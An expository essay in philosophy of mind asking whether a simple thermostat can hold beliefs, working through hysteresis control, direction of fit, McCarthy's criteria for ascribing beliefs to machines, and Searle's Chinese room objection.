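# Can a thermostat believe anything? Degrees of belief and knowledge in simple control systems

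## How a thermostat works, and what believing would add

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature by switching a heater on and off. Since the late 1970s it has also been a standard example in the philosophy of mind, because it is about the simplest machine to which anyone has seriously attributed beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that one may properly say a thermostat believes the room is too hot. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that it differs from a human believer only in degree, since on his account, to have beliefs is to behave in ways that others can predict by assuming beliefs and desires. John Searle, also a philosopher, did not dispute how the device works but denied that it believes anything.

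### The loop and its one bit of memory

A thermostat set to 20°C, with a band of one degree on either side, has two thresholds, 19°C and 21°C. Its sensor, in many older models a strip of two bonded metals that bends as it warms, changes with the temperature of the surrounding air. The device compares the sensor's state with the two thresholds. At 19°C it closes a switch that starts the furnace, which warms the room and the air around the sensor. At 21°C the switch opens, the furnace stops, and the room loses heat until the air is back at 19°C. Engineers call this feedback, or closed-loop control, because the device's effect on the room returns to the device as input.

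Between the two thresholds, the thermostat leaves the furnace as it was when the temperature entered the band, whether on or off. Lee and Seshia's textbook *Introduction to Embedded Systems* models a thermostat with the same set point and a wider band, from 18 to 22 degrees, and calls this strategy hysteresis. It prevents chattering, the rapid switching on and off that a single threshold at 20 degrees would cause whenever the room hovered near that temperature.

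Hysteresis also means that the present temperature does not settle what the device is doing. Suppose the room is at exactly 20 degrees. The furnace may be on or off, and to find out which, one has to know the position of the switch. The whole rule is short:

- if the temperature is 19 or lower, the switch goes to on;
- if it is 21 or higher, the switch goes to off;
- otherwise the switch stays where it is.

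The thermostat's switch has two positions, so it holds one bit of memory. Lee and Seshia define a system's state as whatever about its past affects its reaction to present and future inputs, or "a summary of the past". The thermostat's state records which edge of the temperature band the room reached last, but not how long ago. If the room warmed and cooled in the same pattern twice as fast, the thermostat would switch in the same order, twice as fast. A simulation needs this bit too. In the manual for Vensim, a modelling program, the model of a furnace with a target of 70°F and a buffer of two degrees needs an extra variable for whether the furnace was on a moment earlier.

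*The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) gives equations for the room's temperature, *T*, which changes at the rate −0.1*T* with the furnace off and 5 − 0.1*T* with it on. At 20 degrees, the room is therefore cooling by 2 degrees per unit of time if the furnace is off and warming by 3 if it is on, so the on/off bit alone determines which way the temperature moves from there. If the furnace switches on at exactly 19 degrees and off at exactly 21, the room takes 10 ln(21/19), or about 1.0 units of time, to cool from 21 to 19, and 10 ln(31/29), or about 0.67, to warm back up. It never settles at 20 but keeps rising and falling between the two limits. Henzinger's own model is a little looser, letting the furnace start anywhere between 19 and 18 degrees and stop anywhere between 21 and 22.

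This description covers everything that matters to the thermostat's behaviour without using the word "belief". It does refer to a target, and the argument about minds and machines of this kind began with that idea.

### Purpose without belief

During the Second World War, a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer proposed in an essay that some machines have purposes. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to an attempt by two of them, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would estimate from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be when the shell arrived. He considers the essay central to the founding of cybernetics, then a new field studying complex systems.

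Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, considered only an object's inputs and outputs, and deliberately ignored its inner structure. They called behaviour purposeful when one may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense, because its hands aren't moving toward a final condition, even though it runs in an orderly way and somebody designed it for a purpose. A gun's isn't either, since people can use it to hit things but can equally well fire it at random. The behaviour of a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful, because signals from the target steer it. The torpedo uses negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal governs what the machine does next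 and holds back movements that would overshoot.

The essay never mentions a thermostat, but its classification clearly covers one. A thermostat wired to a furnace is active because the energy for heating comes from the system itself, not from the signal that triggers it. Error controls its behaviour. It is also non-predictive, like the amoeba, which Rosenblueth and colleagues described as merely following whatever source it reacts to. A cat chasing a mouse, by contrast, runs toward where the mouse will be.

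They also applied the analysis to people. A patient with disease of the cerebellum, asked to lift a glass of water to the mouth, swings the hand in wider and wider arcs until the water spills. A light-seeking machine with badly damped feedback misses its target in the same way, with each overshoot causing a larger one in the opposite direction. They suggested, based on this similarity, that the main job of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

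That is a good argument for putting hands and torpedoes in one class of behaviour, but not for giving torpedoes a mental life, since the method set aside inner organisation from the start. The three men also admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but kept the concept of purpose because they found it useful. Purpose in their sense requires a goal condition and a way of correcting error. Belief would also require something in the machine to take the world to be one way or another.

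### Belief, desire and direction of fit

To believe something is to take it to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives ordinary examples, such as the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk, and points out that a person can believe something without thinking about it at the time. To desire something is to want it to be the case, as when a gardener wants it to rain. The content of a belief or desire is what the person believes or desires. Galileo believed that the earth moves, and an English speaker who agrees with him has a belief with the same content, even though Galileo would have expressed it in Italian.

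States with content are about something, as Galileo's belief is about the earth. Philosophers call this property intentionality, though it has nothing special to do with intending to act. Someone who misses a dead friend is in an intentional state and may intend nothing. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano thought that all mental phenomena have this property. He wrote that in love something is loved, in hate hated, "in desire desired and so on" (quoted in an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

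Unlike belief, knowledge requires truth. Suppose a woman hears water on the window and concludes that it is raining. If it is not raining and the noise comes from a neighbour's sprinkler, she believes that it is raining but does not know it. Theories differ on what else knowledge requires, including whether it requires belief. Experience is different from both. A toothache is an experience in the sense that there is something it is like to have one, whatever the person believes about their teeth.

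A belief and a desire can have the same content, as when one person believes that the window is open and another wants it to be. On the usual account, they differ in direction of fit. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains, a belief is supposed to conform to the world and is false if it does not, while the world is supposed to conform to a desire, which is unsatisfied until it does. The standard example comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. If the shopper's list does not match the basket, he has made a mistake in the shopping, but if the detective's list does not match it, the mistake is in the list. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, distinguishes the two cases by how each man fixes the mismatch. The detective alters his list,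 and the shopper alters what is in the basket.

A thermostat has parts that match these two lists surprisingly well. If the sensor's state corresponds to 23 degrees and the room is at 20, the sensor needs fixing. If the dial is at 20 and the room is at 17, the dial is fine and the furnace heats the room. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett uses a thermostat to illustrate the idea that thoughts guide a system to its goals through the actions it takes to be means to them. His thermostat "wants" the room warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will make it so, and closes the switch. He keeps both verbs in quotation marks. The thought he picks is about a means to an end. The sensor varies with the temperature, but the connection between closing the switch and warming the room is built into the wiring, and no part of a simple thermostat varies with whether that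 connection actually holds.

How much the match proves depends on what direction of fit means outside the shopping-list example, and the literature is less settled on this than the phrase's popularity suggests. Anscombe spoke of mistakes, which implies a standard. For the thermostat, the obvious source of the standard is the householder, who wants an accurate sensor and a warm room. The philosopher Michael Smith tried to do without standards and describe only what the states tend to do. On his account, roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when its owner perceives that it is not so, whereas a desire tends to survive that perception and push its owner to change things. The thermostat meets a loose reading of this description, because the sensor's state changes with the air temperature, while the set point stays the same and drives the furnace.

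Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, think that Smith's account fails even for people. They object to its use of a contrary perception, to which a belief is supposed to give way. If having that perception already involves believing what it presents, the account explains belief in terms of belief. If the perception is only an appearance, many beliefs survive it. For example, an experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road still believes the road is dry. Some desires also give way when, on Smith's account, they should last, such as those of a football fan who roots for a team only until it starts losing. Sobel and Copp argue that normative versions, on which a belief *ought* to give way, face much the same problem, because they must also specify what it ought to give way to.

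If they are right, we cannot use direction of fit to work out from scratch which states are beliefs, and the thermostat's meeting that criterion is weaker evidence of belief than it seemed. The driver in their example can also discount an appearance because she has other information to weigh against it. A simple thermostat cannot do this, because it has only one sensor, whose state determines its response.

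### Four questions that run together

People who argue over whether a thermostat believes that the room is too cold are often answering different questions, such as whether the statement is true and whether it is useful. McCarthy kept these two questions separate. He called ascribing a mental quality to a machine legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He used the simple thermostat to show that an ascription can be legitimate without being useful. He maintained, partly as a provocation by his own account, that ascribing beliefs to it is legitimate, but granted that nobody needs to do so to understand thermostats.

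A description can also be useful without being true. A sailor can navigate successfully by treating the stars as fixed to a great sphere turning round the earth, though no such sphere exists. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) base their research method on this possibility in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They observe that writers have long disagreed about whether thermostats and guided torpedoes are agents or only behave in some ways as if they were. They propose to study what it means to treat a system as an agent without taking a side on what a "true" agent would need. Successfully predicting a thermostat's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it is therefore direct evidence that the attribution is useful. It is evidence that the attribution is true only given a theory that connects usefulness to truth, and Dennett's account of belief as a predictable pattern is the best-known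 attempt to supply one.

Whether belief comes in degrees is a separate question, and it can mean two things. One is about confidence. A forecaster who is 70 per cent sure of rain has a degree of confidence, but she is as much a believer as anyone else. The other, which is the one that matters for the thermostat, is whether a thing can be more or less of a believer, as a hill can be more or less of a mountain. Even if it can, the thermostat might still not be a believer at all, because a quality that comes in degrees can be wholly absent. It is also unclear what the degrees would measure. Complexity is the natural guess, but McCarthy rejected it on the grounds that a car is more complicated than a thermostat, yet it is hard to find any beliefs or goals to ascribe to a car.

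The last question is whether the thermostat feels anything. Many people who laugh at the idea of a believing thermostat are probably imagining one that feels the cold. But most of what a person believes at any moment is not conscious, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many theorists, including those who work in computational psychology, allow for mental states that never become conscious. On that view, a thermostat could have a belief without having any experience. Searle, in a 1992 book, held that a mental state must be at least potentially conscious. For anyone who agrees with him, the question of belief cannot be settled before the question of feeling.

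## McCarthy's rules for giving a machine beliefs

McCarthy asked whether ascribing a mental quality to a machine is legitimate and whether it is useful, and the clearest cases of each tend to involve different machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he observed that ascription is most straightforward when we know how a machine is built, as with a thermostat, and most useful when we know very little about its structure. He chose the thermostat because it is simple enough to show clearly what the ascription involves.

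McCarthy's interest was practical. He wanted to write programs that could plan a trip, and such a program has to work out what travel agents and airline computers know. He also wanted to know when a customer could legitimately complain that a booking machine knows he wants a seat to Boston and could give him one, but won't. He became more careful about the general claim as he revised *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. In the abstract of a December 1976 draft, he called ascribing beliefs and wants to machines "correct and useful if done conservatively". In the 1979 version, he called it only "sometimes correct", and sometimes necessary for expressing what we know about a machine's state.

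### One quality at a time

McCarthy ascribed mental qualities separately instead of treating the mind as a single concept. He thought the machines of his day had "rather varied little minds", and he refused to answer people who say that a machine has no mental qualities unless it also does some particular thing. A thermostat could therefore have a belief without having a sense of humour. He meant to be liberal about which machines can have some mental quality, but conservative about the criteria for any particular one.

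McCarthy kept to this policy for the rest of his career. In *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?* (1996), he wrote that we have to understand mind "a feature at a time". In *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* (2006), he attributed his long disagreement with philosophers over the thermostat to their view that only a system with a large set of mental qualities can have beliefs.

McCarthy argued for the policy most clearly in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), a draft for the magazine *Psychology Today*. If we define a mind by most of the qualities of the human mind and then check machines against that definition, he argued, we will conclude that they have no minds and lose the help that everyday psychology gives us in understanding them. That loss is real, but it doesn't show that belief can exist apart from the rest of a mind, and someone who thinks beliefs come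 only in large interlocking sets can accept the loss. To answer that person, McCarthy needed conditions for belief that a machine could meet without having the rest of a mind, and he spent much of the 1979 paper trying to state them.

### Why ascribe beliefs to a program one can read

Suppose we have the complete listing of a program. We can then find out what it will do by simulating it together with its surroundings, and the concept of belief never comes up. McCarthy gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs even so:

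- The listing does not reveal which state the program is in now, and what we can find out about that state may be easiest to express as a belief.
- The simulation may be a billion times too slow, or may require facts about the surroundings that nobody has.
- Talk of beliefs may support general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations could establish.
- Beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than code.
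- They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, so someone fixing a fault can look for a false belief first and only then for the lines of code behind it.
- The difference between two programs may be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe.

Hardly any of this applies to a simple thermostat. Its program is a three-line rule that anyone can simulate in their head. McCarthy did claim one modest benefit, generality. He wrote that across all possible thermostats, the beliefs we ascribe vary less than the mechanisms that measure and represent the temperature. A bent metal strip in one thermostat and an electronic sensor in another can both count as the belief that the room is too cold. But the rule "on at 19, off at 21" covers both devices just as well. McCarthy later used the term "functional stance" for asking what a thing does without regard to its physics or its parts.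 His example was a motel alarm clock, whose user may not notice whether it is mechanical or runs on a quartz crystal. A functional description of thermostats has all the generality he wanted without mentioning beliefs.

All six reasons concern limits on what we can find out. McCarthy used a thought experiment to argue that such limits would remain even for creatures who knew all the physics of their world. He set it in Life, a grid system devised by the mathematician John Conway, in which every cell is either on or off. At each step, an off cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and an on cell stays on if two or three of them are. Every other cell is off at the next step. Large patterns of cells can work as computers, and McCarthy imagined some of them programmed as robots that compete and cooperate.

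These robots could know the rule and the starting state of their world, but any simulation they ran would lag behind events. No general shortcut could exist either, since a robot that could predict its own next move in time could then make a different one. McCarthy concluded that a successful robot would have to treat the others as doing what they believe will achieve their goals, although he admitted he had no idea how to prove this. His conclusion is plausible for robots this elaborate, but they could predict a thermostat made of Life cells without treating it as having beliefs.

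### Predicates, and how to judge them

For a machine of known structure, McCarthy wrote *B*(*s*, *p*) to mean that the machine believes the sentence *p* when it is in state *s*. For a thermostat set to 20°C, one might let *B*(*s*, *p*) hold when the sensor is at 17°C in state *s* and *p* is "The room is too cold". Such a belief predicate is a first-order structural definition. It is structural because it depends on the machine's internal states, whereas a behavioural definition depends on what the machine does or would do. McCarthy thought behavioural definitions awkward for mental qualities because one quality can hide another. He might think someone thick-headed, for example, but be too polite to say so.

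Such a predicate works for only one machine. A general definition would need a predicate *B*(*W*, *M*, *s*, *p*) that applied to any machine *M* in any world *W*. McCarthy did not see how to give one and thought it impossible, but he offered no proof. He came closest to an argument when he discussed the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we could not define an artificial man's mental qualities physically even if we knew every detail of how it was built. McCarthy took Davidson's arguments to show that mental qualities have no first-order structural definition.

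McCarthy instead proposed a second-order definition, and he thought Davidson's arguments did not apply to it. A first-order predicate applies to states and sentences, and a second-order predicate applies to first-order predicates. His β(*W*, *M*, *B*) means that *B* is a "good" notion of belief for machine *M* in world *W*. He counted *B* as good if the beliefs it ascribes agree with our ideas of what *M* would believe, even if many of those beliefs are false.

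A second-order definition does not guarantee that exactly one predicate will satisfy it. In case several do, McCarthy added a rule that a machine in state *s* believes *p* if every reasonably good predicate *B* ascribes *p* to it in that state.

### The criteria

McCarthy called his definition approximate. He began with the set of all sentences a machine believes in a given state. This set should include sufficiently obvious consequences of some of its members. New beliefs should follow from old ones, at least plausibly, or come in through the machine's inputs as observations or messages, and the set should not change too quickly. It should also be as consistent as possible, though he expected that we would sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines, as we do to people.

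The next criterion connects belief with action. McCarthy let some of a machine's beliefs express goals, in the form "It would be good if ...". The predicate *B* is better the more of the machine's behaviour we can explain as doing what it believes will achieve its goals. This makes a goal a special sort of belief, whereas the direction-of-fit account treats belief and desire as different kinds of state. The criterion works on either view, provided that *B* marks which sentences are goals.

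We should count any assertions the machine makes among its beliefs, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. Sometimes we will also want to ascribe introspective beliefs, such as a belief that it does not know how to fly to Boston, but McCarthy did not require every believer to have them.

Finally, he preferred economy, meaning few beliefs that change little from state to state. He stated part of this formally. Suppose that *B*₂ ascribes every belief that *B*₁ does, and some others as well:

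∀*s*, *p* (*B*₁(*s*, *p*) → *B*₂(*s*, *p*)), but not conversely.

McCarthy's rule is to prefer a belief predicate *B*₁ to another, *B*₂, if *B*₁ ascribes fewer beliefs and still accounts for all the state changes and outputs that *B*₂ accounts for. He used this rule to avoid ascribing beliefs to stones. A stone that does nothing has no state changes or outputs to account for, so the rule favors the predicate that ascribes no beliefs to it.

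McCarthy specified stones that "don't change and don't behave". A real stone in a garden warms by day and cools at night, slowly following the air's temperature. One could ascribe to it the belief that the day is warm, and McCarthy did say that we would like to treat internal changes as changes of belief so far as this is reasonable. But the garden stone fails the criterion about action, because nothing it does serves a goal. The same criterion probably explains why McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs to a car, despite its complexity, and perhaps also to a computer's basic hardware without its program, since neither pursues a goal on its own.

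The economy rule only compares belief predicates with one another. A thermostat keeps its beliefs under the rule because the empty predicate, which ascribes no beliefs, leaves its switching unexplained. The three-line rule explains the switching completely, but it is not a belief predicate, so it does not count against the beliefs. McCarthy thought this simpler explanation made the beliefs less useful but no less legitimate.

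### The thermostat's three beliefs

The simplest belief predicate McCarthy could find for a thermostat uses three sentences, which describe the room as too cold, too hot or OK. He assigned these beliefs to the thermostat's states "in the obvious way" and added one goal, that the room should be OK.

The obvious way needs some care. The switch has only two positions, so it cannot by itself distinguish three beliefs, and the sensor's state has to count as part of *s*. For a thermostat with thresholds at 19°C and 21°C, the assignment comes out like this:

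| Temperature at the sensor | Switch | Belief ascribed |
|---|---|---|
| 19°C or lower | on | The room is too cold |
| between 19°C and 21°C, after a cold spell | on | The room is OK |
| between 19°C and 21°C, after a warm spell | off | The room is OK |
| 21°C or higher | off | The room is too hot |

The sensor alone now determines the belief, and the switch, which holds the device's one bit of memory, makes no difference. McCarthy accepted this when he wrote that the thermostat has no opinion even about whether the heat is on. Oddly, in an idealised room that starts warming the moment it reaches 19 degrees and cooling the moment it reaches 21, the thermostat would believe practically all the time that the room was OK, while the furnace went on and off. Predicting whether the room is about to get warmer requires knowing the switch position, which the belief does not provide.

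McCarthy then checked the three beliefs against his criteria. They arise from observation and lead to action consistent with the goal. The thermostat does not reason. He counted its messages to the furnace as commands, so it makes no assertions to compare with its beliefs. It also does not introspect, since it does not believe that it believes the room is too hot.

McCarthy also called the beliefs consistent, and they are, because the thermostat never has more than one of the three at a time. His own reason, that they are all independent of one another, cannot be quite right, because a room that is too cold is not OK. The slip draws attention to the first criterion, on obvious consequences, because anyone who believes that a room is too cold can be expected to believe that it is not too hot. McCarthy's thermostat lacks that second belief, which is acceptable only because none of the three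 sentences contains "not". If we add such sentences to the language, the first criterion favours ascribing the extra belief and economy favours leaving it out.

McCarthy returned to the example in 2006 and gave the thermostat only two possible beliefs, that the room is too hot and that it is too cold. He did not work out how to assign them, but one natural way is to use the switch setting, with "on" for "too cold" and "off" for "too hot". This predicate accounts for more behaviour than the first, because it explains why the furnace is burning at 20 degrees. It does worse on observation, because the belief at 20 degrees depends on the earlier temperature. Each predicate ascribes some beliefs that the other does not, so the formal economy rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

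If both predicates are reasonably good, McCarthy's rule for individual beliefs implies that the thermostat has beliefs only at the edges of its temperature band. He did not mention this result, and it makes the thermostat a stranger device than the one he described in 1979. The predicates agree that the thermostat believes the room is too cold at 19 degrees or lower and too hot at 21 or higher. Between those temperatures they disagree, so the thermostat believes none of the three sentences.

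McCarthy also considered a slightly more complex predicate, which ascribes to the thermostat one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He was not sure which version was better, but he thought the more complex one preferable if we wanted to allow for errors in the thermometer. Suppose a room is at 15°C and the furnace stays off, either because someone has set the dial to 15 or because the dial is at 20 and the sensor reads five degrees too high. The three-sentence predicate ascribes the same belief in both cases, that the room is OK. The more complex one ascribes a belief that the temperature is 15 in the first case and 20 in the second, so it distinguishes a badly set dial from a bad sensor. However, it requires a separate belief for every temperature the sensor can register.

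In both versions, the thermostat can believe something without understanding it. McCarthy saw no need to credit it with the concept of "too cold", because the internal structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language, not the thermostat's.

### A stuck valve, cut wires and a time-sharing computer

McCarthy's house had thermostats upstairs and downstairs that signaled a central system to send hot water to each area. Another thermostat controlled the furnace that heated the water. When the upstairs got too hot, the household wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the flow of water, but a valve was stuck.

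We can use mental terms to distinguish two kinds of fault. A false belief would mean a bad sensor, and a failed attempt means something is wrong between the controller and the water. An engineer could make the same distinction by talking about sensors and valves, so the mental terms add little for anyone who knows the system, but they let a householder who has never seen the pipes ask sensible questions.

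Ascribing beliefs to the system also helped McCarthy say what it lacked. It was built with no way to detect that the valve had failed to close, so he saw no reason to ascribe to it the knowledge that it couldn't turn off the water. The family coped by shutting everything down until the whole house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. McCarthy noted that the system was physically capable of doing this too, but had neither the knowledge nor the will. A better system would check whether its actions had succeeded and report its failures.

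In the second case, someone has cut the wires between a thermostat and its furnace. McCarthy asked whether we should still say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold. He wanted to say so, because it might help in repairing the thermostat. A structural definition allows this because the sensor still responds to the air and the switch still moves, so the device goes through the same states as before, even though it no longer affects the room.

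McCarthy's reason, that the ascription would help a repairman, is harder to square with the rest of the paper. It shows that the ascription is useful, but he had defined legitimacy separately, as expressing the same information about the machine as about a person. His excuse, as he called it, was that our language entitles us to distinguish a broken temperature control system from a mere collection of parts, but he did not say when one becomes the other. If someone throws away the furnace, and then the switch, and keeps the metal strip in a drawer, the strip still bends with the temperature, but it is hard to believe that it still knows anything about a room.

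Mental terms are much more helpful with a time-sharing system, the program that divides one computer's time and resources among many users. People often run such systems for years while making small changes, and the people who fix the errors often didn't write the original system. Suppose a user complains that the system will not run his program. Perhaps it believes that he doesn't want to run, that he has just run, or that he has used up his quota. McCarthy noted that one can often test these hypotheses with surprisingly little understanding of how the system works. For example, one can test the quota hypothesis by looking up the user's account. A programmer who knew the system thoroughly might translate each hypothesis into a statement about the computer's memory, but McCarthy pointed out that an ordinary user usually can't, even if he is a systems programmer.

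A later draft of the magazine article, *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), has an example closer to the thermostat. The instructions for an electric blanket warned that its control, if placed on a radiator, would "think" the entire room was hot and would leave the bed too cold. McCarthy thought the manufacturer could have dropped the quotation marks. He granted that most people can understand such a control without the word "think", but said the word probably helped some customers. The word also lets them work out what will happen in places the instructions do not mention, such as next to a reading lamp.

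He then imagined a home climate controller of the future that knows the temperature each member of the family prefers and detects who is in the room. When several people are there, it compromises, giving weight to whoever has most recently had to put up with someone else's choice. A person in an uncomfortable room might wonder whether the controller has mistaken him for Grandpa or has forgotten what he likes. On McCarthy's account, both this machine and the thermostat have beliefs, but explaining this one without mentioning beliefs would take a long technical appendix in small print. Even a child who could not read that appendix could ask someone to tell the controller that Grandpa isn't here now.

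McCarthy was not entirely consistent about what ascribing beliefs to a machine commits us to. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, he wrote that we need not ascribe to a cash machine the thought that an account is empty, since it is enough to treat the machine *as if* it knew. This leaves open whether the machine really knows anything. But later in the same article he stated flatly that cash machines have beliefs.

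### How much the criteria settle

McCarthy admitted that his criteria were vague, but he thought they should stay rather vague. He thought this would do harm only if they approved widely different beliefs for the same machine. He did not expect that to happen, because he saw his method as similar to solving a cryptogram. Solvers guess at the cipher and at parts of the message until they find a cipher that would turn a plausible text into the cryptogram. They don't prove that their solution is the only one, but a second solution almost never turns up unless the cryptogram is very short. In this comparison, β corresponds to the general idea of a cipher, and *B* to the particular cipher used.

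He later gave a figure for "very short". In the 1999 chapter *Philosophical and Scientific Presuppositions of Logical AI*, he wrote that an English sentence in a simple substitution cipher usually has several readings if it has fewer than 21 letters, and usually only one if it is longer. He believed that a robot's interactions with the world have similar redundancy, though it is much harder to measure. In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) argued that artifacts with more than one possible interpretation are rare and misleading examples that arise only when the problem has some symmetry. He thought "reasonably elaborate" robots would allow only one interpretation.

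This is a reasonable case for elaborate robots, but it counts against the thermostat. A cryptogram of three different letters could stand for "cat", "dog" or hundreds of other words, and a thermostat, with one sensor and a two-position switch, likewise gives us too little evidence to settle on one interpretation. McCarthy's other defence of the vague criteria has the same weakness. He argued that if they allowed radically different ascriptions, we would already have noticed hopeless ambiguities in what we say our acquaintances believe. But we have years of varied evidence about our acquaintances, while a thermostat's behaviour varies very little.

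His choice of language adds to the difficulty. The sentences *p* belong to a language *L*, which we choose for our own convenience, and McCarthy did not assume that the machine represents them. This lets us discuss the beliefs of dogs and corporations without supposing that they think in English, but it also leaves the content of the thermostat's belief largely up to us. McCarthy labelled one state "The room is too cold", but we could as well label it "The air at the sensor is at 19 degrees or below". Either sentence fits the device's states and, given a suitable goal, its actions. If someone puts the control on a radiator, the belief about the room is false, as the blanket maker warned, but the belief about the air at the sensor is still true. None of the criteria clearly favours either sentence.

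The meaning of "good" is more troubling. A predicate is good if it agrees with our ideas of what the machine would believe, and people's ideas about thermostats differ. A reader who is sure that a thermostat believes nothing can accept every criterion as a test of *which* beliefs a believer has, and still deny that any predicate is good for a thermostat. McCarthy's definition of legitimacy is open to the same dispute, because much depends on what counts as the same information. If we learn that a guest believes the room is too cold, we learn that she may ask for the heating to go on, and also that she might change her mind on seeing a thermometer. Saying that a thermostat believes the room is too cold does not imply that it might change its mind in any similar way.

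*Web of properties bleggs rubes thermostats and beliefs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for discussing AI safety research, argues that McCarthy reduced belief to something inside an agent that varies with the truth of a sentence about the world, and so lost the many other properties of human beliefs. That is a little unfair, since a plain thermometer would satisfy this reduced version, and McCarthy's criteria also require action that serves a goal. But the post is right that when we narrow a concept to a few listed properties, we can no longer count on the others. The word "belief" may lead us to expect things of a thermostat that McCarthy's list doesn't justify.

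McCarthy came to think that disputes of this kind were mostly a waste of time. In unpublished notes called *Ascriptionism* (1983), he compared belief to the physicist's concept of momentum, which we cannot observe directly but which helps us make sense of what we do observe. A child who says that the dog thinks the bone is in her left hand has no definition of belief and does not need one. He argued that we should study the centre of such a concept and not its boundaries. The notes also contain the doctrine that things have mental properties only in the sense that we can usefully ascribe them. This is hard to reconcile with the 1979 paper, which treated ascribing beliefs to a thermostat as legitimate even though nobody needed to do it. If having a belief is only a matter of usefulness, the only reason to say that a thermostat has beliefs is that doing so in the blanket leaflet helped a few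 customers.

McCarthy's best reply is a comparison with arithmetic. He wrote that if all the sets we dealt with had one member, we would not bother with the concept of number. But we count one and zero as numbers because the number system makes more sense with them included. He compared the thermostat to one and a stone to zero. Several of his criteria have almost nothing to test in a thermostat, but on this view that does not matter, since multiplying by one is trivial too. One is a number because the same general laws hold for it as for a million. McCarthy had no comparable laws of belief in 1979. He described the axioms in his paper as illustrative and hoped that technical work would eventually replace the controversy, as he thought it mostly had in the foundations of mathematics.

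## Searle's objection that the thermostat believes nothing

McCarthy's criteria help us choose among belief predicates for a thermostat, but they cannot persuade someone who thinks that none fits. Searle (1980) took that position in a few paragraphs of *Minds, brains, and programs*, an article mainly about computers. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article with commentaries from other researchers and Searle's response, so his remarks about thermostats met objections straight away.

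Searle attacked what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other cognitive states. He quoted McCarthy's claim about thermostats to show where this view leads. He gave several reasons for rejecting the claim without separating them, and some are much stronger than others.

### A man in the thermostat

The article is best known for a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives batches of Chinese writing. He follows rules written in English to match the characters by shape alone and hand other characters back. People outside take these for answers to questions about a story, and the answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the man understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program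 cannot be enough by itself for understanding.

A thermostat with a metal strip runs no program, so this argument does not apply to it directly, but we can construct a version that does. Suppose a man is shut in a box with two lamps and a lever. One lamp lights when the air outside the box is at 19°C or lower, the other when it is at 21°C or higher. He has instructions to push the lever up for the first lamp and down for the second, but nobody tells him what the lamps mean or what the lever does. He could keep a house comfortable without any belief about its temperature. Searle described a similar case, in which the man unknowingly receives symbols from a robot's television camera and sends out symbols that move its limbs. He concluded that the robot has no intentional states.

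Several critics replied that the man is only one part of the system. McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, compared the man to Mr Hyde and the process he carries out to Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy argued that Jekyll does, if certain other conditions for understanding hold. Donald Walter, a brain researcher, made the point with a thermostat in his commentary. Neither the bimetallic strip nor the furnace alone keeps a room's temperature within limits, but the two together do.

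Searle's answer was to have the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside the man, and he still understands no Chinese. This answer works less well for the box, because even if the man memorises the two instructions, the connections from the air to the lamps and from the lever to the furnace remain outside his head. If he also replaced the sensor by feeling the air on his skin, he would soon believe that the room was cold.

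In *The milk of human intentionality*, Dennett (1980) objected that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle found this as implausible as saying that a person digests pizza but their stomach and digestive tract don't. In a later exchange in *The New York Review of Books*, Dennett complained that Searle kept missing the point. He wrote that nobody claims the larger system gives the man new powers, only that the larger system has them.

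Walter's example partly supports Dennett by showing that a system can have an ability that none of its parts has. But we can check with a thermometer that the strip and the furnace together regulate the temperature, and we have no comparable instrument for belief. The man in the box therefore does not settle the question, and Searle's case depends on what he said about thermostats.

### A fact to start from

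Searle said he would not argue against McCarthy's claim. He asserted that any study of the mind has to start from the fact that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not. If a theory denies this, he held, the denial is a counterexample to the theory, and the theory is false.

This kind of reasoning is respectable, since most of us would give up a theory of dreams if we learned that it implied that bricks dream. However, Searle's starting fact combines two claims, that humans have beliefs and that thermostats have none, and the first is much more secure. It is about as certain as anything in the subject. The second is a judgment about an unusual case, and we should expect a good theory to correct some judgments of that kind.

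Another commentator, John Marshall, suggested that later science might refute the claim that thermostats have no beliefs, as it refuted the claim that tables are solid. Searle replied that physicists had discovered unknown facts about the inside of tables, whereas we already know the relevant facts about thermostats. To show that thermostats have beliefs in the sense that people do, he said, we would have to discover, for example, that by some miracle they had nervous systems capable of supporting mental states.

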